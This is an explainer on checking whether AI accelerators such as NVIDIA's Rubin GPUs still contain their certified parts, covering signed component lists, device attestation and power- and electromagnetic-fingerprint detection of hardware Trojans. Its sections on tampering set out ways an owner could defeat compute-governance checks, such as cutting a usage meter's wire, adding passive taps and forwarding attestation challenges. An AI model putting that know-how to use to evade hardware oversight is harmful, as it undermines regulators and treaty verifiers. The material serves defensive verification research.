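# Verifying that AI accelerators still contain their certified components

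## What is inside an AI accelerator and how it could be altered

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, together with its memory, package and the circuit board that supplies it with power and data. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU) that NVIDIA designs for data centres. A government, a treaty body or a customer may examine an accelerator before it goes into service, approve it and record its components. Anyone who later relies on that approval needs a way to check whether the accelerator has changed since.

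Suppose an inspector returns to an accelerator they approved two years ago. The owner has kept it behind locked doors since then, and technicians have probably opened it for repairs. The right serial number on the label and the expected speed on a test program are only weak evidence that the components are unchanged, because a label is easy to copy and an accelerator with an extra chip on its board may still pass every functional test.

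The owner is the prover, the party that operates the hardware and must show compliance. The inspector works for the verifier, the party that checks compliance. The verifier relies on a reference record, which contains the component list and physical measurements stored at certification. A certified component is a part whose identity and design someone examined and recorded at certification. Each later inspection compares the machine with the reference record and can produce two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a genuine unit as altered, while a miss accepts an altered unit as genuine. For any one measurement, a stricter comparison reduces misses but increases false alarms.

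Even a low rate of false alarms matters at the scale of the industry. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that by December 2026 NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks of its newest accelerators a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. A check that wrongly flagged one genuine unit in a hundred would produce about 720 false alarms a month. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes fitting accelerators with hardware that checks compliance with agreed rules. One of its design requirements is that false positives be rare, because each one disrupts an AI developer's work.

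Much of the interest in such checks comes from compute governance, the attempt to steer how people develop and use AI by monitoring or controlling computing hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual argument for this approach, which is that data and algorithms are easy to copy, whereas hardware is physical, can be withheld, and is made by very few companies. High-end AI chips were also less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule can target them without affecting most other chips. Some proposals build the rule into the hardware, for instance as a meter that counts the chip's operations and reports the total to a regulator. This works only if the hardware remains unaltered. If the owner disconnects the meter from the chip's real activity and feeds it a false signal showing less activity,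 the regulator will keep receiving reports that are correctly formatted but false. The paper therefore treats resistance to physical tampering, including by states, as an open research problem.

### The layers of a current accelerator

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, is a fair example of what an inspector would face. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes a design with two compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, at its centre. Each is about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Smaller dies beside them handle the links to the host processor and to other GPUs. The device has 336 billion transistors. NVIDIA designs the silicon, and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures it.

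Eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of several memory dies, sit around the compute dies. In June 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive confirmed Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as suppliers. The Korea Herald's *Huang confirms Vera Rubin in full production with Korean memory* cites industry estimates that give SK hynix 60 to 70 percent of the volume and Samsung 25 to 30 percent. Two genuine Rubin GPUs from the same month can therefore contain memory from different manufacturers. A reference record that lists only "HBM4" would not help an inspector notice if one manufacturer's memory had been swapped for another's. If inspectors instead applied a record taken from one unit to all the others, genuine GPUs with a different supplier's memory would trigger false alarms.

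The dies and memory share a package, which has a substrate that carries them, a metal stiffener to resist warping, and a two-part lid that spreads heat. IntuitionLabs names Ibiden and Unimicron among the makers of substrates for the preceding generation, GB200, though its account of the supply chain is not the most reliable. Because the package hides its contents, an inspector would have to X-ray it or take off the lid to count the memory stacks or look at the dies.

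At the circuit board level, it is less clear what counts as one accelerator, because Rubin GPUs share a board. NVIDIA mounts two of them with one Vera central processor on a single board, which it calls a superchip, and puts two superchips in each compute tray. The central processor's own memory sits in sockets, so a technician can swap the modules. Separate companies manufacture the boards. Electronics360's *TechInsights Teardown* (2025) lists an 18-layer circuit board from the Chinese firm Victory Giant in a server with eight GPUs of the earlier B200 type.

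Voltage regulators take up a good part of the board. According to Chu and colleagues, power enters at 50 volts, one converter lowers it to 12, and further regulators lower it to about 1 volt for the processors. The board draws around 4,800 watts, which at 1 volt means thousands of amperes, so the last conversion has to happen close to the chips. The regulators, their capacitors, the copper planes in the board and the wiring on the die make up the power delivery network. Several firms compete to supply the parts. Electronics360 lists components from Infineon, Monolithic Power Systems and Texas Instruments, although these were on the server's main board, not the GPU module. For GB200, TweakTown's *AOSL is a new GB200 supplier* cites an analyst's report that Alpha and Omega Semiconductor would join Renesas and Monolithic Power Systems partway through the product's life. If so, an NVIDIA-approved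 board from a late production run could carry regulators that are in no early reference sample (a unit known or assumed to be genuine).

The network interface and the management controller are the outermost parts. The network interface connects the accelerator to machines in other racks. The management controller is a small independent computer that switches the system on, monitors it and updates it. Both were already separate pieces in the GB200 generation. The labelled tray in ASUS's *ESC NM2N721 E1* has a network board and a management module alongside the superchips. They are further separated in Rubin, where the network chips, NVIDIA's ConnectX-9, sit on plug-in modules at the front of the tray, with two chips for each GPU. In NVIDIA's reference design, one management controller, a chip from the Taiwanese firm Aspeed, sits on another plug-in module, the BlueField-4, which handles networking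 and security for the whole tray.

Chu and colleagues expect most large cloud companies to change that arrangement by replacing the BlueField-4 module with their own hardware or a cheaper network card. These companies usually design their own management modules too, and NVIDIA allows both changes. A certifier therefore has to decide which parts the certificate covers. If it covers only the GPU package, the operator is free to change the parts that power the package and connect it to the outside. If it covers the tray, the certifier needs a separate record for each large customer's version. The choice matters for governance because Petrie and Aarne suggest making one of these parts, the network card or the management controller, the device that checks compliance. They suggest this because an outside party could retrofit such a part to existing accelerators, but an owner who wanted to evade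 the checks could replace it just as easily.

One Rubin rack holds 72 GPUs and 1.3 million components, of which roughly 1,300 are chips, according to NVIDIA figures reported in The Decoder's *With Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia adds dedicated inference hardware to its platform* (2026). Much of the rest consists of small parts such as capacitors and resistors, which often have no serial number. NVIDIA says more than 80 partner companies support the rack design. The parts are also harder to see than they used to be, because a single liquid-cooled plate covers Rubin's entire superchip board, including the regulators, and a layer of liquid metal joins the plate to the GPU lids. An inspector has to interfere with the machine by removing the plate before they can see the board.

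### Four kinds of change

Someone could alter an accelerator by adding, removing, or replacing a part, or by changing the inside of a chip. The examples here are hypothetical.

An attacker might add a thin circuit board between the network module and its connector to copy the traffic passing through. How much an added probe can collect depends on where the data travels. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks on chips that run trained neural networks, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out that an attacker with access to the wires between a processor and separate memory chips can read and change the traffic. Placing the memory inside the processor's package prevents most of this access, and some published threat models for GPUs assume that HBM is as trustworthy as the processor die. The Vera processor's memory is socketed, so it lacks this protection.

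Someone could alter an accelerator by removing a component, such as the sensor that reports when the enclosure is opened. If they also tie the sensor's signal line to the "closed" level, the accelerator computes exactly as before. Performance tests cannot detect this kind of change because the missing part never contributed to performance.

Substitution includes both installing a network card that looks like the certified one but ignores a limit on how many accelerators may work together, and replacing a failed regulator with an equivalent from another maker. Both can leave much the same physical evidence, a part that differs from the record. An inspector who finds a substitution therefore has to ask the prover to explain it, and the prover may have an invoice showing that it was a repair.

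An alteration inside a chip does not change its part number, package or position on the board. A focused ion beam, a laboratory instrument that chip designers use to correct prototypes, can cut a single wire in a finished chip, such as the one that carries a usage meter's output. Doing this through the layers of a modern package without ruining the device would take rare skill and equipment, and the attacker would have to repeat it on every unit. A cheaper method is to manufacture a chip with the malicious circuit already in it and swap it for the original. Both methods produce a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a circuit that may stay inactive until something triggers it. Lee and colleagues describe Trojans that leak data, corrupt results or disable a device. A Trojan with a sufficiently rare trigger passes ordinary factory tests because the tests never set it off.

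An inspector can see an extra board, but nobody can see one cut wire among 336 billion transistors from outside, so the evidence for such a change has to be indirect. It can come from side channels, which are physical effects of a circuit's operation, such as its power use or electromagnetic emission, that carry information about the circuit. The term comes from the study of attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to infer the data it is processing. An inspector instead checks whether the same chip, doing the same work, still produces the same measurements. A set of measurements that characterises a piece of hardware is called its physical fingerprint.

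Power draw can mislead an inspector even without an attacker. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin ships with two default power settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts, and that software selects between them. Unchanged hardware can therefore draw very different amounts of power from one day to the next, and an inspector who does not control the setting might mistake a configuration change for a hardware change.

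Firmware, the low-level code stored in the machine's chips, is a borderline case in this classification. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which somebody replaces a chip's firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the code's digital signature. On a device without protection against such glitches, the check can wrongly succeed. Every component is still in place afterwards, so a parts inspection would find nothing. Attestation, the device's own signed statement about its identity and code, is the check meant to detect this change.

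### Changes before and after certification

Comparing an accelerator with a reference record can reveal only changes made after the record was created. If the owner solders a malicious chip to the board a year after approval, the board no longer matches the record, and an inspector can easily find the chip. But if a contract manufacturer fitted the same chip before approval and the certifier failed to recognise it, the record includes the chip, so a later inspector will find no difference and pass the compromised accelerator.

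Trojans inserted during design or fabrication fall on the earlier side of that line. Lee and colleagues see the risk growing as chip designers buy circuit blocks from other firms and outsource manufacturing to foundries. A certifier has to look for such Trojans by examining the design itself or comparing the new unit with a reference sample. The comparison can reveal tampering that affects only some units, but not a Trojan in the masks, the stencils from which the foundry prints every copy, because the sample would contain it too.

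Petrie and Aarne raise a further case, in which no record exists. If manufacturers add the compliance-checking chip as a separate step, an attacker can divert some of the accelerators before that step. Those units are never certified, so inspecting certified machines will not find them. Finding them requires counting the accelerators that leave the factory. Petrie and Aarne instead propose building the checking circuit into the main chip, so that nobody can obtain the chip without the circuit.

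It is uncertain how well a certifier could check an accelerator for tampering before approving it. In 2025, Islam, Tabassum and colleagues found in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that the field had no comprehensive, standardised platform for assessing the security of accelerator hardware, and that existing tools mostly tested for performance and general correctness. Research on Trojans and side channels is also more established for general-purpose processors and encryption chips than for AI accelerators. Some of the attacks that Lee and colleagues discuss, such as reading secrets out of on-chip memory after a power cut, had worked only on general-purpose microprocessors. If a data-centre GPU matches its record, it is probably the one that was approved, but an inspector's confidence that it was free of tampering at approval depends on the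 quality of the original examination.

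## Component lists and signed device identities

Software can do part of an inspection without anyone opening the machine. It compares the parts the machine reports with a signed list from the factory, and verifies the identity of any part that holds a secret key. Several computer manufacturers already offer this kind of check for laptops and servers, and NVIDIA offers just the identity check for its data-centre GPUs.

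### Signing the list and comparing it later

*Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and the drive maker Seagate. The demonstration used laptops, servers and hard drives, but no AI accelerators.

After assembly at the factory, software reads the make, model and, where there is one, the serial number of each part it can find. The manufacturer writes these into a file called a platform certificate and signs the file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the manufacturer signed the list and that nobody has edited it since. The certificate also identifies a security chip in the machine, typically a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small processor that stores keys. This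 stops an owner from presenting one machine's genuine list as another's.

To make the later comparison, Dell's tool for servers first checks the signature on the list and traces the signing key back to Dell. It then sends a challenge to the server's management controller, which has to answer using a private key unique to that server. If either step fails, the tool stops before it looks at any parts. Otherwise it reads the current inventory, compares it with the list, and logs which parts the factory installed and which are there now.

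The NIST team tested detection by giving Intel's tool the component list for a different machine. They tested the laptop monitoring software on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, by changing its virtual hardware. The tools flagged both mismatches, which confirms that the comparison works, but nobody installed a physical part made to look like the original. Diamond and colleagues also say that their evaluation was not a red-team exercise, in which someone plays the attacker.

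A disguised part would be harder to detect because much of the inventory is self-reported. Intel's tool, for example, gets its information about network devices from Windows. A counterfeit network card could report the make, model and serial number of the card it replaced, and the list would still match. Seagate's drives are harder to imitate because each drive uses its own key to sign a timestamp sent by the tool, which then checks the signature against Seagate's certificates.

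A list's usefulness also depends on what the manufacturer put in it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Platform Certificate Profile* (2020), the industry standard behind these lists, requires the certificate to name the manufacturer, the model and the security chip. The machine's serial number and the entire component list are optional, and this version of the standard classes the list among properties "not security related". A valid certificate can therefore be useless for detecting a swapped part. In its summary of the current version, from January 2026, the Trusted Computing Group gives the component list more prominence and presents it as an answer to calls for a hardware bill of materials, but says only that a certificate can contain one. A certifier of accelerators would have to make the list compulsory.

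### Recording authorised changes

After a repair, a machine no longer matches its original list, so the standard provides for delta certificates. Each one lists only the parts added, changed or removed, and refers back to the previous certificate. To work out what the machine should now contain, a verifier applies each delta to the original list in order. If technicians have replaced the network card twice, the machine should contain the card named in the second delta. A delta cannot cover a new TPM, because replacing that chip would break the link between the machine and its original certificate.

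Diamond and colleagues say that the organisation that owns the computer generally signs the delta. That makes sense for a company checking its own laptops, since the company wants to know about tampering. But if the owner is the prover, it could install a malicious card and then sign a delta that makes the card look authorised. The Trusted Computing Group allows anyone to issue these certificates and leaves each verifier to decide which issuers to trust.

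Two of the companies in the NIST demonstration handled updates without an owner's signature. With Intel's system, the owner's administrator uploads the new configuration and Intel's service produces new signed files, so Intel is signing information supplied by the owner. With Dell's servers, Dell's technicians generate the new list on site and Dell signs it again. Dell's procedure is closer to what an inspector of accelerators needs, although it still relies on the technicians. A treaty or regulator could go further and require the verifier's own signature on every delta.

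### How an accelerator proves its identity

A platform certificate describes the machine from the outside, whereas attestation is a signed report from the chip itself. Gloria Z (2026) explains the general method, which processors and GPUs share, in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. (TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator should be unable to read.) The manufacturer burns a unique secret key into each chip. That key certifies a second key, which signs the chip's reports. The manufacturer also issues certificates that link these keys to its own root key. Without these certificates, a verifier could not tell whether the key that signed a report belonged to one of the manufacturer's chips.

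As the chip starts up, it computes a hash of each piece of firmware it loads. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different number. Engineers call these hashes "measurements".

To request a report, a verifier sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once. According to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the driver passes the request to a processor inside the GPU, which returns signed measurements. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks the verifier then makes. The certificates must lead back to NVIDIA, and none may have expired or been revoked. The signature must be valid, and the nonce must match the one sent, which rules out an old report. The measurements must equal the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver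 and start-up firmware. The result also gives the GPU's model and unique identifier, and shows whether its debugging functions are on.

Unlike most methods an inspector might use, this check runs on data-centre accelerators. However, one of the listed checks still names only the Ampere and Hopper generations, which are both older than Rubin.

The standard way for the other chips in a tray to identify themselves to the host is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), from the industry body DMTF. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the chips that support it, including the ConnectX-9 network chips that Rubin trays use, the switch chip that links GPUs, and BlueField-3, the predecessor of Rubin's BlueField-4. NVIDIA installs one of the ConnectX-8's certificates during manufacture, in memory that nobody can overwrite. Customers can add their own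 certificate chains in other slots, so an inspector must check that the chip's answer comes from NVIDIA's chain, not one the prover installed.

Attestation of an NVIDIA GPU proves that a key certified by NVIDIA signed the report and that the reported hashes match the published ones. NVIDIA says this proves that the GPU is genuine and running authentic firmware, but whether it does depends on what the attacker changed.

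### Three alterations

Suppose the owner swaps the certified network card for another genuine card of the same model. The new card's certificates and firmware are valid, so attestation alone succeeds. An inspector can detect the swap only if the record includes the original card's serial number or unique identity. If the new card is a counterfeit that copies the old serial number, the component list matches, but the card fails an SPDM challenge because it lacks the original's secret key. An inspector therefore needs both the list and the challenge. Even then, an attacker could keep the original card running elsewhere and forward the challenge to it, and the original would return a valid signature.

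If cloud companies install their own network cards, those cards would also have to support SPDM, and the verifier would need certificates and reference values from each company.

An undeclared passive part, such as a capacitor, a resistor or a thin board that taps the wires to the network module, has no processor, key or serial number that software can read. It cannot answer a challenge, and no inventory tool will list it. None of the items in NVIDIA's list describes the parts on the circuit board. The closest is an optional record of the GPU's data links to the switch chips, but a passive tap on a link would not change the link's identifiers. The electronic check therefore misses an added part unless that part causes errors.

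Straps may be a small exception. These are pins that some chips read at power-on to get a few of their settings, and small resistors on the board hold them high or low. NVIDIA includes security-related straps in the measurements of the ConnectX-7 network card, so changing one of those resistors could change a hash. But NVIDIA leaves this hash out of the reference file it publishes for the card, so an inspector could use it only by recording the card's value at certification.

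Suppose an attacker has cut the output wire of a GPU's usage meter but left the secret key and firmware unchanged. The GPU still computes the same hashes and signs them with the same key, so every check succeeds. The hashes cover code and settings, which the chip stores as bits, but not how the transistors are connected.

A fault in NVIDIA's own system shows how narrow this electronic check is. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel by burning fuses, tiny one-time switches on the chip, and then keep working normally. This authorised repair changes the measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so a correctly repaired GPU failed attestation. Yet the check would miss an attacker who cut a wire without changing the fuses.

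Replacing the whole chip with a newly made one is harder because the new chip needs a key that the verifier accepts. The attacker would have to extract the original key or get the manufacturer to certify another. Gloria Z points out that anyone who could do either might produce valid reports for any firmware without having the chip. Gloria Z also mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from random differences in the silicon, as a way to depend less on the manufacturer.

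Extraction is a serious possibility when the suspect owns the hardware. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, which requires attestation, excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model, and they cite work that broke the mode at low cost. NVIDIA designed the mode mainly for customers who rent GPUs and worry about the operator's software, but in an arms-control setting the operator may be a state with a laboratory and years of access.

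### What a physical reference record has to add

The electronic records described so far contain names, serial numbers, identities and hashes. To catch an added resistor or a cut wire, a certifier also has to store physical evidence, such as images, power traces or impedance curves. That makes the record harder to create and keep.

Reference values can be recorded once for each design or separately for each unit. NVIDIA publishes its values per design, and its public service indexes them by product and firmware version, according to a wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body. This works because the same firmware has the same hash on every GPU. Physical measurements differ slightly between genuine units, so a per-design record has to allow for manufacturing variation, and a small alteration within that allowance might go undetected. A per-design record also cannot reveal that the owner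 has swapped one genuine unit for another.

A record for each unit avoids these problems but takes far more work. At the reported shipping rate of about 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, measuring each GPU for ten minutes would take 12,000 hours a month, enough to keep about 17 test stations running day and night. A certifier could reasonably compromise by recording the serial numbers and signed identities of every unit, measuring a sample of each design thoroughly, and taking one or two quick measurements of each remaining unit.

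Whichever it chooses, the record has to identify the revision of each part that was measured. For Rubin this would include the memory supplier, the maker of each voltage regulator and the version of the circuit board. Intel's system for laptops and servers already records some of this information. Diamond and colleagues report that its files contain part, batch and lot numbers. The Trusted Computing Group also lets a component's entry point to that component's own certificate, so the board's manufacturer could sign its own list and the accelerator's certificate could refer to it. Capacitors and resistors without serial numbers would need entries by position, value and maker.

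Test conditions need to be recorded with the same care. Someone repeating a power measurement two years later has to know the original power setting, temperature, firmware version, test program, instrument, instrument calibration and probe position, and whether the cooling plate was on. Component lists have a smaller version of this problem, because two programs can read the same part differently. The Trusted Computing Group handles it with registries that let the issuer state how it collected the information. A physical record would need something similar for every measurement, or an inspector could not tell whether the part or the test had changed.

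Someone has to keep the record of certified components, and a match proves nothing if the prover can edit that record. NVIDIA signs its reference files and hosts them outside customers' systems, which protects the files from operators but not from NVIDIA or a government with influence over it. Even Intel's attestation system, which has its own verifier, relies on NVIDIA's service to compare the GPU with the stored values. Gloria Z thinks treaty parties would probably not accept relying only on hardware vendors from one country.

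The prover and the verifier could each keep an encrypted copy of a physical record and exchange hashes of the file on the day of certification, so that neither could later alter its copy unnoticed. If an authorised repair changed the measurements, they would add a new signed entry and keep the old one, as with delta certificates.

Confidentiality is a reason not to share reference data. Petrie and Aarne note that accelerator designs are generally proprietary, and detailed images of a board or die could help a competitor copy it or an attacker find its weak points. A manufacturer can publish a hash of its firmware and keep the code secret, but this does not work for power traces. Two traces of the same GPU are never exactly equal, so their hashes would differ even if nobody had altered the hardware. The inspector needs the reference trace, or at least a numerical summary of it, to judge how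 closely a new trace matches.

The parties could put the record in a computer they had both examined, load the new measurements, and have it release only the result of the comparison. The manufacturer would not have to hand over its circuit diagrams, since the new measurements are compared only with those of the approved unit. But an inspector who found an unexpected part after a mismatch would probably have to see some of the design, perhaps on the manufacturer's premises, to decide whether the part belonged in the accelerator.

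Operators also have secrets, including which accelerators they have and where. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects users' IP addresses and the unique identities of their GPUs, which could reveal to an outsider who has which accelerators and roughly where. A shared physical record would raise the same concern if it linked each unit to a site. The custodian could file the measurements under each accelerator's identity and leave the accelerator's location in a separate register that only the verifier holds.

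## Fingerprints from power use and electromagnetic emissions

An added circuit draws current whether or not it has a serial number, so a power measurement can in principle reveal alterations that never show up in a component list. Each logic gate on a chip drives wires and the inputs of other gates, which together behave like a tiny capacitor. When the gate's output changes from 0 to 1, current flows from the supply to charge this capacitor, and when the output changes back, the charge drains to ground. During each change the gate also connects the supply straight to ground for an instant, which wastes a little more charge. Gates that are not switching still leak a small current. A formula in UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, combines these effects into the chip's total power:

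P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + I × V

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, Q the charge wasted each time a gate switches, f the clock frequency, N the amount of switching and I the leakage current. An added circuit increases the leakage term whenever the chip has power, but it increases the switching term only when its own gates switch. Since only the switching term depends on the clock, an inspector can separate the two by running the same test at a fast and a slow clock speed.

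A changing current also produces a changing magnetic field, which a small coil held just above the chip turns into a voltage. A probe on the supply line measures the total current drawn by everything on that line, whereas a coil about a millimetre across responds mainly to the circuits beneath it. The coil therefore detects small local changes better, but its reading also shifts if the inspector puts it back in a slightly different place.

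### Recording and comparing traces

To take a fingerprint, the inspector runs a fixed test program on fixed input data hundreds or thousands of times and records the current or the field with an oscilloscope, an instrument that samples a voltage many times a second. The recordings never start at exactly the same moment, so software shifts them until a distinctive feature, such as the jump at the start of the computation, lines up, and then averages them. Averaging reduces random noise by the square root of the number of runs, so 10,000 runs reduce it to a hundredth. If the alignment is poor, averaging also blurs events that last only a few clock cycles, which may be the ones the inspector is looking for.

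An averaged trace can contain millions of readings, so the inspector reduces it to a smaller set of features, such as the strength of the signal at each frequency. They then calculate how far these features are from those in the reference record. If the distance is outside the tolerance band, which has to allow for manufacturing variation, the unit needs closer inspection.

According to Tehranipoor and Koushanfar's *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues were the first to use this approach against hardware Trojans, in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). (An IC, or integrated circuit, is a chip.) The tester records the power use of a few chips from a batch, then takes those chips apart layer by layer and compares them with the original design. If they contain no Trojans, their power recordings become the reference for the rest of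 the batch.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on simulated power traces, not on manufactured chips. According to UNM's slides, they simulated circuits for AES and RSA, two common encryption methods. Some of the Trojans activated after a certain number of clock cycles, and others when a particular value appeared. Jin and Makris, in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, report that the Trojans in the RSA tests ranged from 0.01% to 1.4% of the size of the main circuit, but the upper end is 10% in the slides. The simulations also included manufacturing (process) variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%.

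The main difficulty was process variation, the small manufacturing differences between chips. Averaging repeated measurements of a chip removes noise but not the effects of these differences. The smaller Trojans drew much less power than the difference between two genuine chips, so a simple comparison could not detect them. Agrawal and colleagues used Karhunen-Loève expansion, a statistical technique that finds the patterns in which genuine chips vary. Suppose genuine chips differ mostly because some draw more power than others throughout the test. A Trojan that adds a little current at one moment will leave the total within the normal range, but it will change the shape of the trace in a way that process variation does not. By looking for differences outside the usual patterns, the team could detect Trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the circuit around them.

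Jin and Makris call the paper a milestone, but they think the method works only when the Trojan is fairly large for the chip and process variation is fairly low. The size requirement is a serious problem for accelerators, because a Trojan occupying just 0.01% of a Rubin GPU would have about 34 million transistors, and useful Trojans can be far smaller. Jin and Makris simulated a simple counter Trojan that took up the area of 24 basic gates, or roughly 100 transistors.

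### Making a small Trojan stand out

One response is to measure many small parts of the chip instead of its total power. Jin and Makris simulated 990 genuine and 800 altered copies of an encryption circuit and collected 10,432 signal delays from each. A Trojan inserted into a signal's path slows that signal noticeably, even if its effect on total power is negligible, and they detected every Trojan of this kind. A Trojan built as a counter was harder to detect because it only read a signal without interrupting it. According to UNM's slides, the study assumed that the delays could be measured precisely. Other researchers have added measuring circuits to the chip for that purpose.

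Testers can also measure current in several places at once. UNM's slides describe an experiment by Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues (2010) on 45 real chips made with IBM's 65-nanometre process. Each chip had four supply connections and built-in transistors that could imitate the leakage of a Trojan. The researchers switched on these imitations at nine positions and ten levels of current, from 8 to 62 microamperes, producing 4,050 altered measurements to compare with 45 clean ones. On a clean chip, the currents through two supply connections tend to rise and fall together, so extra leakage near one of them upsets the relationship. The team detected more of the imitations after using calibration circuits built into the chips to correct for differences in wiring resistance.

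An inspector would struggle to repeat this on an accelerator because the package hides the connections to each die and the board feeds many of them from shared copper planes. The manufacturer would probably have to build the sensors in. In *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine propose an array of sensors that map the supply voltage across the whole chip. But they assume that an attacker alters entire production lots, never a single device, so the method is poorly suited to catching an owner who tampers with a few approved machines.

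All of these methods compare one chip with others of the same design. An inspector with a record for each unit can instead compare an accelerator with its own earlier traces, and process variation may even help. If an attacker has swapped the whole chip for a doctored copy, the copy will have different manufacturing variations, so its trace might not match the record even if the Trojan is too small to detect. The inspector would learn only that the chip was a different one, but the prover would have to explain why. It is not yet known whether the difference between two copies of a data-centre GPU is large enough to remain detectable after two years of ageing and a change of instruments.

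### Trojans that are waiting

The comparison is hardest when the Trojan is inactive. A typical Trojan has a trigger, which detects some rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) explains that the payload's gates barely switch until the condition occurs, and the trigger switches only in short bursts when its input signals change. The capacitance that keeps the chip's voltage steady smooths out these bursts before they reach a probe on the supply line. A coil near the chip can pick up faster changes, but it also picks up interference. The paper's experiments on programmable chips confirmed that dormant Trojans are much harder to detect than active ones. Its solution is to transmit a signal at the chip and measure the reflection, which is a form of active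 probing.

A cut wire would probably be about as hard to detect. If someone disconnects the output of a usage meter, a few gates downstream stop switching, and the total power falls by a tiny amount.

Passive measurement may still detect a dormant Trojan, because the Trojan leaks current and some designs contain parts that run continuously. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) trained a neural network on the frequency spectra of power traces from an AES circuit. The circuit ran on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so the same silicon could run it with or without a Trojan. Across eight types of Trojan, the network distinguished dormant Trojans from clean circuits with an average accuracy of 89.6%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, since about half the traces came from clean circuits. The network detected one type every time, because that Trojan's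 counter runs even before the trigger fires. Accuracy was lowest, at 77.3%, for a Trojan that works by varying the leakage current.

An inspector could not expect to do as well. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each Trojan on labelled examples of it, but an inspector does not know in advance what an attacker has built. The traces for each Trojan also came from a single FPGA at 25°C. When the researchers distorted the test traces to imitate process variation, average accuracy fell to 88.7% at a distortion of 5% and 80.4% at 20%.

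Senevirathne, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2026), in *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations*, relied less on examples of Trojans. They trained a model on clean traces to predict each power reading from the previous 50, expecting its predictions to be worse for an altered circuit. They still needed some labelled traces from altered circuits to set the prediction error that would count as a sign of a Trojan. When they added artificial noise to clean traces to test the method's limits, the model reliably detected deviations of at least 3% of peak power but began to miss smaller ones. These were again small circuits on an FPGA board. If the same proportion applied to a Rubin GPU at its 2,300-watt setting, a Trojan would have to draw about 69 watts to be reliably detected. Averaging readings over a long, steady workload might lower that threshold considerably,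 but a Trojan of a few thousand gates would draw a tiny fraction of a watt.

### Detection without a reference sample

A certifier examining a new design may have no clean chip for comparison, for example because the Trojan is in the foundry's masks. In early 2026, Mahsa Tahghigh and Hassan Salmani of Howard University published three papers on detecting Trojans from electromagnetic emissions without a reference sample. All three used AES circuits rather than accelerators.

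*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a way to detect Trojans that wait for a trigger, by checking whether a chip behaves in two distinct ways. Tahghigh and Salmani put an encryption circuit on an FPGA board and moved a 1.25-millimetre probe over an 8-by-8 grid to find where the encryption was most active. At that spot, they recorded emissions at 500 million samples a second while the circuit encrypted 1,000 different inputs. Software turned each trace into an image of its frequencies over time. An image-recognition neural network reduced each image to 512 numbers, and a statistical step reduced those to one.

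The method then fits a Gaussian mixture to the 1,000 results, describing them as a blend of one or more bell curves. It treats the curve with the most traces as normal behaviour. The anomalous share is the average probability, across all traces, that a trace belongs to another curve. The method also compares one curve with two using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity. A chip counts as suspect if two curves score better than one by at least 10 points and the anomalous share is at least 20%, although a share between 20% and 30% also requires supporting evidence.

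| Circuit | Effect of the Trojan | Anomalous share | BIC advantage of two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 0% | −19 |
| Trojan 1 | leaks the encryption key | 50% | 2,760 |
| Trojan 2 | leaks the key, triggered twice | 40% | 3,251 |
| Trojan 3 | switches encryption off for one input | 21% | 194 |
| Trojan 4 | switches encryption off for a set of inputs | 35% | 135 |

The method classified all five circuits correctly, but five are too few to estimate how often it would be wrong, and Tahghigh and Salmani give no rates of false alarms or misses. Instead of using a reference sample, the method assumes that the chip behaves normally in most traces and that the Trojan fires in a sizeable minority of them. The researchers met this assumption by supplying the trigger values themselves. They also say that a triggered Trojan may show up in only 2 to 5% of traces, and a chip with such a Trojan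 would pass under their 20% rule. The method also could not detect a Trojan that never fired during the test.

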